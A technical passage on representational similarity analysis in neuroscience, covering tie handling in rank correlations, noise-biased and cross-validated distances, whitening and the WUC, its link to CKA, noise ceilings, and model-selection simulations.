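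Breaking ties at random always produces the numbers from 1 to n again, so x·y is the only part of the formula that can change. Because the ties in one RDM are broken independently of those in the other, the average of each product is the product of the average ranks. A tied entry's average rank over all the ways of breaking the tie is just the rank it shares with the other tied entries. The expected Spearman correlation is therefore

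rho-a = 12(x·y)/(n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1),

where x and y now contain average ranks. No random draws are necessary. In the example, x·y is 88 for the true model and 87 for the category model, which gives 12 × 88/210 − 4.2 = 0.829 and 12 × 87/210 − 4.2 = 0.771.

The usual Spearman correlation differs from rho-a only in the denominator. The squared deviations of the category model's ranks add up to 13.5, compared with 17.5 for ranks without ties. Rho-a divides by 17.5 whatever the model, which gives 13.5/17.5 = 0.771. Spearman's correlation divides by √(13.5 × 17.5), which gives 0.878.

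Maurice Kendall described rho-a in 1948. Schütt and colleagues proposed it for comparing RDMs because tau-a is slow to compute, which matters when an analysis recalculates every score thousands of times to estimate its uncertainty. How much slower tau-a is depends on the software. A simple program for Kendall's correlation compares every pair of entries, so its running time grows with the square of the number of entries. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of entries.

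The noise ceiling remains a problem even with a faster program. Its upper bound is the highest average score that any RDM can achieve across all the subjects' RDMs. For tau-a, finding that RDM is the same problem as Kemeny-Young voting, in which each voter ranks the candidates and the winning order has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. Here the subjects are the voters and the RDM entries are the candidates.

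The best RDM is hard to find because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three subjects rank three entries from smallest to largest as P, Q, R; Q, R, P; and R, P, Q. Two subjects put P below Q, two put Q below R, and two put R below P, so no single order satisfies every majority. With three entries, one can check all six orders, but checking every order of 4,186 entries is impossible. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Nili and colleagues used an iterative search starting from the average ranks. If such a search misses the best RDM, the upper bound comes out too low, and a model may seem to have reached the ceiling when it has not.

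To find the RDM with the highest average rho-a across subjects, the analyst only has to average the subjects' ranks. A candidate RDM's average score depends on the subjects only through these averages, so the best RDM puts its entries in the same order. Schütt and colleagues recommend rho-a for comparisons of order, and rsatoolbox keeps tau-a mainly for comparison with earlier results. The two coefficients treat ties equally fairly, but they can disagree about detailed models because rho-a, like Spearman's correlation, gives more weight to large misorderings.

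### When the category model is right

A brain region might distinguish only between categories. The category model would then be true, and the detailed model's order within each category would be arbitrary. The 36 datasets apply to this case too. The category model scores higher under Spearman's correlation in 27 of them, while under tau-a and rho-a it wins no more often than the detailed model. Tau-a and rho-a are therefore fair to detailed models, but they give a model no advantage for leaving out false detail. An analyst who tests many detailed models on a single dataset will probably find one that, by luck, scores higher than a correct category model.

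This error is still less harmful than Spearman's bias toward ties, which has the same direction in every subject. An arbitrary order will help a model in some subjects and hurt it in others, so a test across subjects should usually find no significant difference, and the researcher can choose the simpler model on other grounds.

One could also treat a tie as a prediction that two dissimilarities are equal. Urbano and Marrero suggest, as future work, a coefficient that would count a tie as an error whenever the two items differ in the true order. The category model in the example would then score (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. But this would be a poor rule for brain data, because noise makes almost all measured dissimilarities differ, even those whose true values are equal.

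### Low scores and software defaults

If the data have no ties, a model with ties can't reach a tau-a of 1. The category model's score of 0.600 is the highest it could get on any such dataset. For two equal categories of 46 images, the maximum is about 0.50 for tau-a and 0.75 for rho-a. A score of 0.4 may therefore mean that a category model has captured most of the category structure, though the same score would be less impressive for a detailed model.

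Category matrices of this kind are common. *RSA* (2018), a post on a brain-imaging methods blog, names tau-a as one of two methods the field had settled on for summarizing how well a person's matrix matches a reference matrix. In its example, two of the six entries should show higher similarity than the other four, so the highest possible tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53.

Ties also occur in models without explicit categories. Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, asked people to list the features of 40 objects and measured how much the lists overlapped. The researchers chose tau-a because many pairs of objects had no features in common and so received the same maximum dissimilarity. The conceptual RDM had a tau-a of only 0.11 with an RDM from a language model, although the relationship was highly significant (p < 0.00001).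 Ties may partly explain the low score, but a weak relationship would also produce one.

Researchers who ask their software for Kendall's correlation often get tau-b. Nili and colleagues warned that Matlab's function returns it, and SciPy's does so by default. SciPy has no separate option for tau-a, on the grounds that the variants agree when there are no ties. Even in rsatoolbox, the "kendall" option gives tau-b, and users have to request "tau-a" or "rho-a" by name. MNE-RSA, another Python package, uses Spearman's correlation by default and offers tau-a as an option (*Source code for mne_rsa.rsa*). If a paper reports only "Kendall's tau" for a category model, readers can't be sure which coefficient it used.

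Readers can often correct the published scores without the original data. If the measured RDM has no ties, tau-a equals tau-b multiplied by the square root of the share of comparisons that the model does not tie. For the category model in the example, this is 0.775 × √(9/15) = 0.600. The multiplier depends only on the model, so switching from tau-b to tau-a cannot change which of two brain regions fits a given category model better. It can change only the ranking of models that tie different shares of the comparisons.

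## How noise distorts the comparison: bias, correlated errors and whitening

Pearson's correlation favors the true model in most datasets if noise makes the dissimilarities too high as often as too low. Ordinary distances between noisy patterns don't meet this condition because noise makes them too large on average. The errors in different entries of an RDM are also correlated. Analysts can remove the bias by choosing a suitable pattern distance, and account for the correlated errors by choosing a suitable RDM comparator.

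### Why noise makes distances larger

Suppose that a voxel's true responses to two conditions differ by δ, and that noise changes the measured difference to δ + ε. The squared difference is then

(δ + ε)² = δ² + 2δε + ε².

The noise averages to zero, so the middle term does too. But the last term is a square, so it can't be negative. Its average is the variance of ε, so noise inflates the squared difference by that amount on average. If the noise in the two conditions is independent, the variance of ε is the sum of their noise variances. A noise variance of 1 in each condition therefore adds 2 to the expected squared difference, even when the true difference is 0.

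Diedrichsen and colleagues average the squared differences over channels, so the inflation shrinks with repeated measurements but not with more voxels. If the analyst averages the patterns from M independent measurements before calculating the distance, the expected value is d + v/M, where d is the true squared distance and v is the noise variance of the difference in a single measurement.

Suppose that conditions 1 and 2 belong to one category and conditions 3 and 4 to another, and that every condition has a noise variance of 1:

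| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True squared distance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected measured distance | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A model that predicts the true distances has a Pearson correlation of 1 with both rows, and its rank correlations are the same for both. But its cosine falls from 1 to 0.989, while the cosine of a model with no structure, which predicts six equal distances, rises from 0.962 to 0.992 and is now the higher of the two.

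When noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, Pearson's correlation stays the same only if the RDM contains squared distances. If noise raises squared distances of 0, 9 and 16 to 9, 18 and 25, their square roots change from 0, 3 and 4 to 3, 4.24 and 5. The gap between the first two roots was three times the gap between the last two, but is now only 1.6 times that gap. The order of the distances doesn't change, so rank correlations don't either.

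Noise affects correlation distance differently. It pulls the correlation between two patterns toward 0, and so their distance toward 1. If half the variance in each measured pattern is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 becomes about 0.4, and the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the proportion of noise is the same for every condition, all the distances move the same fraction of the way toward 1, which again leaves Pearson's correlation and the rank correlations unchanged.

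### When some conditions are noisier than others

No comparator cancels unequal inflation. Suppose that four conditions evoke exactly the same pattern, so all the true distances are 0. Each measured pattern has a noise variance of 1, except that condition 4 has half as many trials as the others, perhaps because the researchers excluded trials with errors. Its noise variance is therefore 2. Each expected distance is the sum of two noise variances:

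| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected measured distance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Model in which only condition 4 differs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between these rows is exactly 1, although the brain region doesn't distinguish between any of the conditions. The usual Spearman correlation is also 1. Tau-a is 0.6, the highest value these ties allow, and the cosine is 0.83.

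Distances in a real dataset would scatter around these values, but more voxels would make the false structure clearer. A distance with an expected value of 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.28 with 100 independent voxels and about 0.09 with 1,000, while the gap between the expected values of 2 and 3 stays the same.

Correlated noise also creates false structure, because noise that two conditions share cancels out when the analyst subtracts one pattern from the other. This is a particular risk in fMRI, where the blood response is slow and conditions that follow each other closely share some of their noise. Suppose four conditions always appear in the same order, and the noise in neighboring conditions correlates at 0.15. The expected distances are then 1.7 between neighbors and 2 for the other pairs. A model that groups condition 1 with 2 and condition 3 with 4 has a Pearson correlation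 of 0.71 with these distances, while a model that groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has a correlation of −0.71. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated noise of this kind with no signal, Pearson's correlation was higher for the first model in about 77% of datasets.

### Cross-validated distances

The inflation arises because the calculation multiplies noise by itself. A cross-validated distance avoids this by multiplying only differences from independent measurements.

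The analyst first divides the data into M partitions, usually scanner runs, and estimates a pattern for each condition in each partition. For a given pair of conditions, the analyst subtracts one pattern from the other within each partition. The next step is to multiply the difference from one partition by the difference from another, channel by channel, and average the products over the P channels. The final distance is the average over all pairs of different partitions:

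cross-validated distance = Σ (δₘ · δₙ) / (M(M − 1)P), summed over all m ≠ n,

where δₘ is the measured pattern difference in partition m. With two partitions, the product for one channel is

(δ + ε₁)(δ + ε₂) = δ² + δε₁ + δε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

The last three terms all average to zero, because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other. Only the true squared difference remains.

For example, suppose a voxel's responses to condition A are 3 in the first run and 1 in the second, and its responses to condition B are 1 and 2. The differences are 2 and −1, so the cross-validated distance is their product, −2. The ordinary distance is the square of the average difference, 0.25. A true squared distance can't be negative, but an estimate that averages to 0 when the conditions don't differ must sometimes fall below 0.

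In the example where condition 4 had fewer trials, all six cross-validated distances would average to 0. They would also average to 0 if neighboring conditions shared noise, as long as the noise was independent between partitions. Scanner runs make good partitions for this reason.

Researchers often combine cross-validation with the noise rescaling of Mahalanobis distance, and call the result the crossnobis distance. In simulations from *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), crossnobis distance improved model selection over squared Euclidean distance when noise was correlated across voxels, but not when noise was independent. This comparison can't separate the effect of cross-validation from that of the rescaling.

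*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that with two partitions, cross-validation amounts to subtracting a measure of the noise. The cross-validated distance equals the average squared distance between different conditions in different partitions, minus the average squared distance between repetitions of the same condition. In the one-voxel example, the squared distances between A and B across runs are 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. The squared distances between the two runs are 4 for A and 1 for B, averaging 2.5. Subtracting gives −2, as before.

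They propose also using the distances between different conditions within the same partition, which are 4 and 1 here. The average distance between A and B becomes 1.5, and the estimate becomes −1. Using more distances reduces the variance. The new version was more accurate in simulations and slightly more reliable on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields. But it works only if the partitions are random. If two conditions share noise within a run, the distance between them in that run is too small, and the bias returns.

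Cross-validation can't fully correct a correlation distance. Caplette and Lippé propose a version that subtracts the correlation between different conditions from the correlation between repetitions of the same condition. Its average is near 0 before a stimulus appears and rises afterward, whereas the ordinary correlation distance starts near 1 and falls. But noise still pulls all the correlations toward 0, so the distances underestimate real differences. If all the conditions are equally reliable, the distances shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change cosine similarity.

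### What cross-validation costs

Cross-validated distances vary more from one dataset to the next. For normally distributed noise that is independent across P channels, the variances are:

| Distance estimate | Noise term | Signal term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2v² / (M²P) | 4vd / (MP) |
| Cross-validated | 2v² / (M(M − 1)P) | 4vd / (MP) |

Cross-validation makes the noise term larger by a factor of M/(M − 1), because it leaves out M of the M² products of partitions that the ordinary distance uses. The factor is 2 for two partitions and 1.14 for eight. The signal term is the same for both distances, so the sum of the two terms increases by a smaller proportion when the true distance is large.

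Suppose there are 100 channels, two partitions, no true difference and v = 2. The ordinary distance has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while the cross-validated distance has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Here the bias is much larger than the extra variability. But if the bias is the same for every pair of conditions, Pearson's correlation removes it, so only the extra variability matters. Dividing the same data into more partitions reduces that extra variability, as long as the partitions remain independent.

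In return, zero again means no difference. The distances in the category example average 1 and 2 again, instead of 3 and 4, so cosine can use their ratio. This helps distinguish the true model from a rival that predicts distances of 0 within categories and 1 between them. Pearson's correlation can't separate the two models because their predictions have a correlation of 1. Their cosine is 0.94, so cosine can separate them given enough data.

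### Why errors in an RDM are correlated

The distance between conditions 1 and 2 and the distance between conditions 1 and 3 both depend on the measured pattern for condition 1, so their errors are correlated even if the noise is independent across patterns.

Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the independent noise in three conditions, each with a variance of 1. The noise in the two pattern differences is n₁ − n₂ and n₁ − n₃. Each has a variance of 2, and they share n₁, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Squaring two normally distributed variables with a mean of zero squares their correlation, so the errors in the two squared distances have a correlation of 0.25. Distances with no condition in common, such as the distance between conditions 1 and 2 and the distance between conditions 3 and 4, have uncorrelated errors.

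These values assume no true differences between the conditions. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that estimates of larger true distances have larger variances and covariances. The derivation also assumes normal noise, which describes neurons' spike counts poorly because they vary more at higher firing rates. For such data, Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend taking the square root of the firing rates before calculating distances.

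A correlation of 0.25 may seem small, but it affects many entries at once. Let V be the matrix of correlations between the errors in all the entries. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that vary independently of each other, and its eigenvalues are the variances of these patterns. There are only three different eigenvalues, here in relative units for K conditions:

| Pattern of error | Variance | Number of patterns | Variance with 92 conditions | Number with 92 conditions |
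|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the distances rise or fall together | K | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| Some conditions move away from all the others, while others move closer | K/2 | K − 1 | 46 | 91 |
| All remaining patterns | 1 | K(K − 3)/2 | 1 | 4,094 |

(Diedrichsen and colleagues print the last count as K(K − 3), but the counts must add up to the K(K − 1)/2 entries in the RDM.)

With 92 conditions, the 91 patterns in the second row are only about 2% of all the patterns, but they account for half of the error variance. The imbalance grows with the number of conditions, even though a smaller proportion of the pairs of entries share a condition. Ordinary cosine and Pearson correlations do not correct for this imbalance, so they weight a discrepancy that noise often produces as heavily as one that it rarely produces.

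### Whitened Pearson correlation and the WUC

Whitening rescales the RDM vector so that its errors are uncorrelated and equally large. The analyst multiplies both RDM vectors by V^(−1/2), then calculates the cosine or Pearson correlation. For a data vector d and a model vector m, the whitened cosine is

dᵀV⁻¹m / √((dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)).

To compute the whitened Pearson correlation, the analyst first subtracts each vector's mean. The whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity (WUC) is the whitened cosine computed on cross-validated distances.

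Two models of a small dataset show the effect:

| | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 | Cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | | |
| Model 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.980 | 0.926 |

Model 2 is closer to the data entry by entry, so it has a higher ordinary cosine. But noise in condition 4 could explain all of Model 1's errors, because it would change three distances at once. Explaining Model 2's errors would require a less likely combination of noise in several conditions. Whitening takes this into account by dividing the squared error of each pattern by the pattern's variance. With four conditions, the variances are 4, 2 and 1. Model 1's squared error falls from 6 to 3 because its pattern has variance 2, while Model 2's stays at 4 because its pattern has variance 1, so Model 1 has the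 higher score after whitening.

Whitening doesn't always change which model fits best. In the example with correlated noise, the two category models differ only in a pattern with variance 1, so whitening with this V leaves the choice between them unchanged.

The full covariance matrix depends on the unknown true distances. An analyst could estimate it repeatedly, but this is slow and requires separating the signal in each voxel from the noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues instead use the covariance that would apply if all the true distances were zero. They report that this brings model selection close to the theoretical optimum in their simulations. If some conditions are noisier than others, the analyst can include this in V. In the example with fewer trials for condition 4, the error variance of its distances is 9/4 that of the others. Cross-validation removes the bias in these distances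 but doesn't make them more precise, so the comparator should still give them less weight.

Some papers also use "whitening" for the rescaling of voxels in Mahalanobis distance. That rescaling is part of the pattern distance and deals with noise correlations between voxels, whereas RDM whitening is part of the comparator and deals with correlations between pairs of conditions. An analysis can use both. Correlated voxels do not require a different V, because they raise the error variance of all the distances by the same factor when there is no true signal. In one simulated block of 216 voxels, the strongest correlations reduced the effective number of voxels to 15 but did not change the relative sizes of the eigenvalues.

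Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend whitening in every analysis that uses the sizes of the distances, and argue that it never makes inference worse. When Schütt and colleagues resampled recordings from mouse visual cortex, whitened measures were better on average at distinguishing brain areas, but unwhitened measures did slightly better for some areas.

### How whitened cosine becomes linear CKA

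Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure for comparing neural networks. It equals the whitened cosine between RDMs of ordinary squared Euclidean distances if the noise is independent and equally large in every condition.

CKA begins with inner products instead of distances. The analyst subtracts each channel's mean across conditions, multiplies the patterns for conditions i and j channel by channel, and averages the products over channels. This gives an entry Gᵢⱼ in a K × K matrix G. Linear CKA is the cosine between all the entries of two such matrices:

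CKA = Σ GᴬᵢⱼGᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σ(Gᴬᵢⱼ)² · Σ(Gᴮᵢⱼ)²).

The matrix G contains the same information as the distances, because expanding the square gives

dᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ.

If g is the list of all entries in G, the RDM vector is therefore d = Tg, where each row of T has a 1 for Gᵢᵢ and Gⱼⱼ and a −1 for Gᵢⱼ and Gⱼᵢ. The inner product of a row with itself is 4, and the inner product of two different rows is 1 if they share a condition and 0 if they don't. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.25 and 0, which are the correlations in V. So TTᵀ equals 4V, and the factor of 4 cancels in a cosine.

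The whitened product of two RDM vectors is then

dᴬᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹dᴮ = gᴬᵀTᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹Tgᴮ = gᴬᵀgᴮ.

The last step works because Tᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹T leaves every centered matrix of inner products unchanged. The whitened cosine therefore has the same numerator as CKA, and the same argument applies to the denominator.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, reaches the same result with a shorter derivation. Subtracting the row and column means from the full matrix of squared distances removes the terms Gᵢᵢ and Gⱼⱼ and leaves only −2G. The factor of −2 cancels in the cosine between two such matrices, so that cosine is linear CKA. This double centering differs from Pearson's correlation, which subtracts a single mean from the entries above the diagonal. rsatoolbox uses an equivalent formula of this kind to avoid inverting V, which has about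 17.5 million entries for 92 conditions.

An example with three conditions can be checked by hand. Systems A and B each have one channel, with responses 1, −1 and 0 in A and 1, 1 and −2 in B. Their squared distances for pairs 12, 13 and 23 are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9). The ordinary cosine between these distances is 1/3, although the two channels are uncorrelated. Williams notes that for three points in a plane the ordinary cosine can't be lower than this. Linear CKA and the whitened cosine are both 0, and Pearson's correlation between the distances is −1.

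In this example, both systems distinguish conditions 1 and 3, yet the whitened cosine is 0. This contradicts Diedrichsen and colleagues' claim that the WUC will be above 0 for any model that predicts a positive distance between two conditions that differ in the data. Their claim is true of ordinary cosine. A whitened cosine of 0 means that no linear combination of one system's channels can predict the other's responses.

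### Bias in CKA

Ordinary CKA uses biased distances, so it can be high for two unrelated systems. Noise adds about the same amount to every distance, so the RDMs of two noisy systems both approach the RDM in which all conditions are equally distant. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA of random matrices, which simplifies to P/(P + N + 1) when each system has N stimuli and P channels. Two unrelated sets of random patterns, each with 92 stimuli and 1,000 channels, would have a CKA of about 0.91.

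Murphy and colleagues also compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings. When they shuffled the brain responses so that these no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, while a debiased version dropped to zero. With the responses in the correct order, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI but still about zero for MEG, so the high ordinary CKA scores for MEG were not evidence of a match.

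Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of G, where each pattern's noise is multiplied by itself, and adjusts the centering to match. Unlike cross-validation, it doesn't need repeated measurements, but the noise must be independent across conditions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections, including this one, account for the limited number of stimuli but not for the bias from recording only some of a region's neurons.

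Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. The WUC has a similar limitation, because only its distances are unbiased. Random errors in those distances still lengthen the data vector in the denominator, so even the true model tends to score below 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of models on a given dataset, because the data vector is the same for all of them.

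The squared Euclidean distance between the two centered matrices, which Xiong and colleagues call the squared centered kernel distance, can be estimated without bias. Up to a constant, it equals the squared Euclidean distance between double-centered RDMs. Two presentations of each stimulus are necessary and sufficient to remove the bias when noise is correlated across neurons, as it often is in the brain, but one is enough when the noise is independent. The disadvantage of this distance is that, like any Euclidean comparison of RDMs, it depends on the overall scale of the responses.

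### Why WUC scores need a baseline

A Pearson correlation of 0 means that the model's distances have no linear relationship with those in the data. The WUC has no such convenient reference point. Like ordinary cosine, it is often close to 1 simply because most distances are positive in both the model and the data.

Suppose the true distances in the category example were 4 within categories and 5 between them. A model with the wrong categories, grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, would have a Pearson correlation of −0.5 with the true distances. Its whitened cosine would be 0.94, which, although close to 1, is lower than the 0.98 for a model in which all conditions are equally distant.

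Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore recommend including a model in which all distances are equal as a baseline. Its score has to be calculated for each dataset because it depends on the true geometry and the number of conditions. For example, if there are two categories of equal size, with distances of 1 within them and 2 between them, the baseline is 0.87 for four conditions and 0.30 for 92. A WUC of 0.8 would be below the baseline with four conditions but far above it with 92.

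### How to calculate the noise ceiling

The upper bound of the noise ceiling is the highest average score that any RDM could achieve across subjects. For most comparators, the analyst can find the best RDM by preparing each subject's RDM and averaging the results:

| RDM comparator | How to prepare each subject's RDM before averaging |
|---|---|
| Cosine | Divide by its length |
| Pearson | Subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation |
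| Whitened cosine | Divide by √(dᵀV⁻¹d) |
| Whitened Pearson | Subtract the mean, then divide by √(dᵀV⁻¹d) |
| Spearman or rho-a | Replace the entries with their ranks |
| Tau-a | Use ranks as an approximation, or as the start of a search |

Averaging works because a cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1. A candidate RDM's average score across subjects is therefore its inner product with the average of the subjects' scaled vectors. This score is highest when the candidate points in the same direction as that average. The same argument applies to Pearson's correlation if the vectors are centered before scaling.

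The upper bound is too high because the average includes the subject whose RDM it predicts. For the lower bound, Nili and colleagues leave out one subject at a time, average the others' RDMs, and score that average against the RDM of the subject left out. This bound is too low because the average of a limited number of subjects is noisy. The true model's expected score should lie between the two.

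How far apart they are depends on the number of subjects. Suppose that the RDMs of every pair of subjects have a Pearson correlation of r. With n subjects, the bounds are

upper = √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n) and lower = r√(n − 1)/√(1 + (n − 2)r).

For 12 subjects and a correlation of 0.2 between their RDMs, the upper bound is 0.52 and the lower bound is 0.38. As the number of subjects increases, both approach √0.2, or 0.45. If the RDMs are uncorrelated, the lower bound is 0, but the upper bound is still 1/√n for n subjects. For 61 people this is 0.128, the value that *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) gives for the bias in its upper bound.

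That study also uses an alternative called correction for attenuation. It estimates the reliability of the group's average RDM by comparing two halves of the sample, then divides each model's correlation with the average RDM by the square root of that reliability. The reliability was 0.732, so the divisor was 0.856. The best model accounted for 21% of the reliable variance, a corrected correlation of about 0.46. The same model reached 51% of the noise ceiling, which is higher because the study divided by the ceiling's lower bound.

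*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) calculates both bounds as Spearman correlations with the participants' average RDM. With Spearman's correlation, the average that includes every participant gives a strict upper bound only if it is an average of ranks. Otherwise, another RDM could score higher.

The RDMs can also come from repeated sessions with one person. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* uses the WUC to compare each session's RDM for finger movements with the average of the other sessions. This gives a lower bound on how close to 1 a good model could be expected to come.

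Neither bound reveals a bias that all subjects share. If every subject had half as many trials for condition 4 as for each other condition, ordinary distances would create the same false structure in every subject's RDM. Both bounds would rise, and a model in which only condition 4 differs could reach the ceiling even if the brain region responded identically to all four conditions.

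## Simulations in which the right model is known

In a simulation, the researcher generates the data from a chosen model, so the right model is known, whereas with brain data nobody knows it. A comparator's model selection accuracy is the share of simulated datasets for which it ranks that model first. With two candidate models, guessing gives 50%.

Some of these tests change the pattern distance and the comparator at the same time, so working out which one produced a result takes some care.

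### Two models of four conditions

Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions and 50 voxels. They compared two methods, Pearson's correlation on ordinary squared distances and cosine on cross-validated ones. They divided the data into 2 to 12 partitions while keeping the total amount of data the same, and generated datasets from each of two models in turn. Four versions of the simulation gave different winners:

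| Noise | How the two models differ | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated at 0.15 between neighboring conditions | Which conditions belong together | Pearson with two partitions, cosine with more |
| Independent | Which conditions belong together | Pearson, by a margin that shrinks with more partitions |
| Independent | Only the ratio of the distances between and within categories | Cosine, with Pearson at chance |
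| Independent | Both the grouping and the size of the distances | Cosine, narrowly, with many partitions |

These simulations reuse the correlated noise and the two category models from the earlier example of noise shared between neighbors. When the data were pure noise, Pearson's correlation assigned 76.8% of the datasets to the model that groups neighbors (1 with 2 and 3 with 4), while cosine on cross-validated distances split them evenly between the two models. When the data contained a signal, Pearson's correlation chose the right model 65.1% of the time, regardless of the number of partitions.

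That average hides a large difference between the two models. Suppose that the gap between their scores varies normally, with the same spread whichever model is true. The two percentages then imply that Pearson's correlation was right for about 89% of the datasets from the model that groups neighbors, but for only 41% of those from its rival. Without the bias, the same signal would give 69% for both. Cross-validation removes the bias but adds variance, so the estimates become:

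| Estimated share correct | Ordinary distances | Cross-validated, 2 partitions | Cross-validated, 3 partitions | Cross-validated, 12 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the model that groups neighbors | 89% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Data from its rival | 41% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Average | 65% | 64% | 66% | 69% |

This calculation leaves out the part of the variance that grows with the signal, but it fits the published result that cross-validation is slightly less accurate on average than ordinary distances with two partitions and more accurate with three or more. Even with two partitions, cross-validation is not biased toward either model. Ordinary distances would lead a researcher to the wrong model more often than not whenever the rival was true.

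The choice between Pearson's correlation and cosine does not affect this result. Both models contain the same distances in different places, so their vectors have the same mean and the same length. For any RDM, both measures therefore choose the model whose entries have the larger sum of products with the data. Pearson's correlation on cross-validated distances would also have split the pure-noise datasets evenly, and cosine on ordinary distances would have made the same mistakes as Pearson's correlation. The choice also has no effect in the version with independent noise. Pearson's correlation did better there because it was applied to ordinary distances, which vary less and had no harmful bias to remove.

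The choice of comparator matters when the models differ only in the ratio of their distances, because only a comparator that uses the zero point can separate them. Pearson's correlation stays at chance however good the data are. Rank correlations would too, because both models put the distances in the same order.

In the mixed case, the zero point helps but isn't essential. Cosine similarity uses this extra information, but the benefit outweighed the added variance of cross-validated distances only when there were many partitions. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend cross-validation as a safeguard because, they argue, it reduces accuracy only slightly. Their simulations support this claim for experiments with many independent runs, but less clearly for experiments with only two.

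### Fingers, chords and images

Models of four conditions are too simple to show how much whitening helps, since some pairs of them differ only in ways that whitening leaves alone. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore also simulated data for three published fMRI experiments:

| Experiment | Entries in the RDM | Candidate models |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of 5 fingers | 10 | Everyday hand use, muscle activity |
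| 31 combinations of fingers, like chords on a piano | 465 | Everyday hand use, muscle activity |
| 92 images of objects | 4,186 | Layers of an image-recognition network |

(The paper's results section gives 92 images and eight layers, while its methods section gives 96 images and seven layers.)

The two models of finger movements are hard to tell apart. One predicts that the motor cortex represents two fingers similarly if people often move them together in daily life, and the other predicts this if the fingers use the same muscles. For the five fingers, the models' RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 0.85.

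The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets from each model at each of several signal strengths. Each dataset had 160 voxels and eight runs. They compared the true model with one rival at a time, so chance was 50% even for the network layers. They scored the models with Pearson's correlation on ordinary distances and with cosine on cross-validated distances, each with and without whitening.

The simulations also included pattern component modeling (PCM), to show how well any method could do. PCM calculates how probable the measured activity patterns are under each model, without using RDMs. It assumes that the signal and the noise are both normally distributed, which was true in these simulations. Under that assumption, choosing the model that makes the patterns more probable is the most powerful test possible, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. PCM's accuracy is therefore an upper bound for every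 comparator.

Both unwhitened methods fell clearly short of this bound in all three experiments. Whitening improved them substantially and in many cases brought them close to the bound, even though the whitening matrix assumes that all the true distances are zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues infer that the unwhitened methods lost accuracy mainly because they treat the errors as uncorrelated, and much less because they treat the errors as equally large.

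The advantage of the WUC over unwhitened cosine seemed to grow with the number of conditions, but the three experiments also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the number of conditions, the researchers reused the five-finger data. They started with 5 conditions and 32 partitions, then relabeled the odd partitions as measurements of five new conditions, which gave 10 conditions and 16 partitions. Two more rounds of relabeling produced 40 conditions and 4 partitions. PCM's accuracy stayed roughly the same, as expected, since the underlying data were the same, while the WUC's advantage increased at each step.

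The 40 conditions in this test are eight copies of each finger, so many of the true distances are zero. With 40 different movements, the geometry would differ and the gain might be larger or smaller. But both comparators used the same cross-validated distances at each step, so only whitening can explain the difference between them.

The simulations so far used normal noise that was independent across voxels, which fits the assumptions of both PCM and the formula behind whitening. Real noise fits them less well. When the researchers repeated the relabeling test with moderately skewed noise, and then with noise that had more extreme values, the advantage of the WUC still grew with the number of conditions. They also simulated the 31 finger combinations with noise that was correlated across neighboring voxels. At the highest correlation, whitened Pearson correlation chose the right model in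 64.3% of cases and PCM in 62.4%. PCM lost its advantage because its noise model was now wrong, so its accuracy is an upper bound only when its assumptions hold.

These checks cover modest departures from normal noise, but not head movements, scanner drift or a few very bad runs, which could affect many voxels and conditions at once.

### Finding a layer of AlexNet

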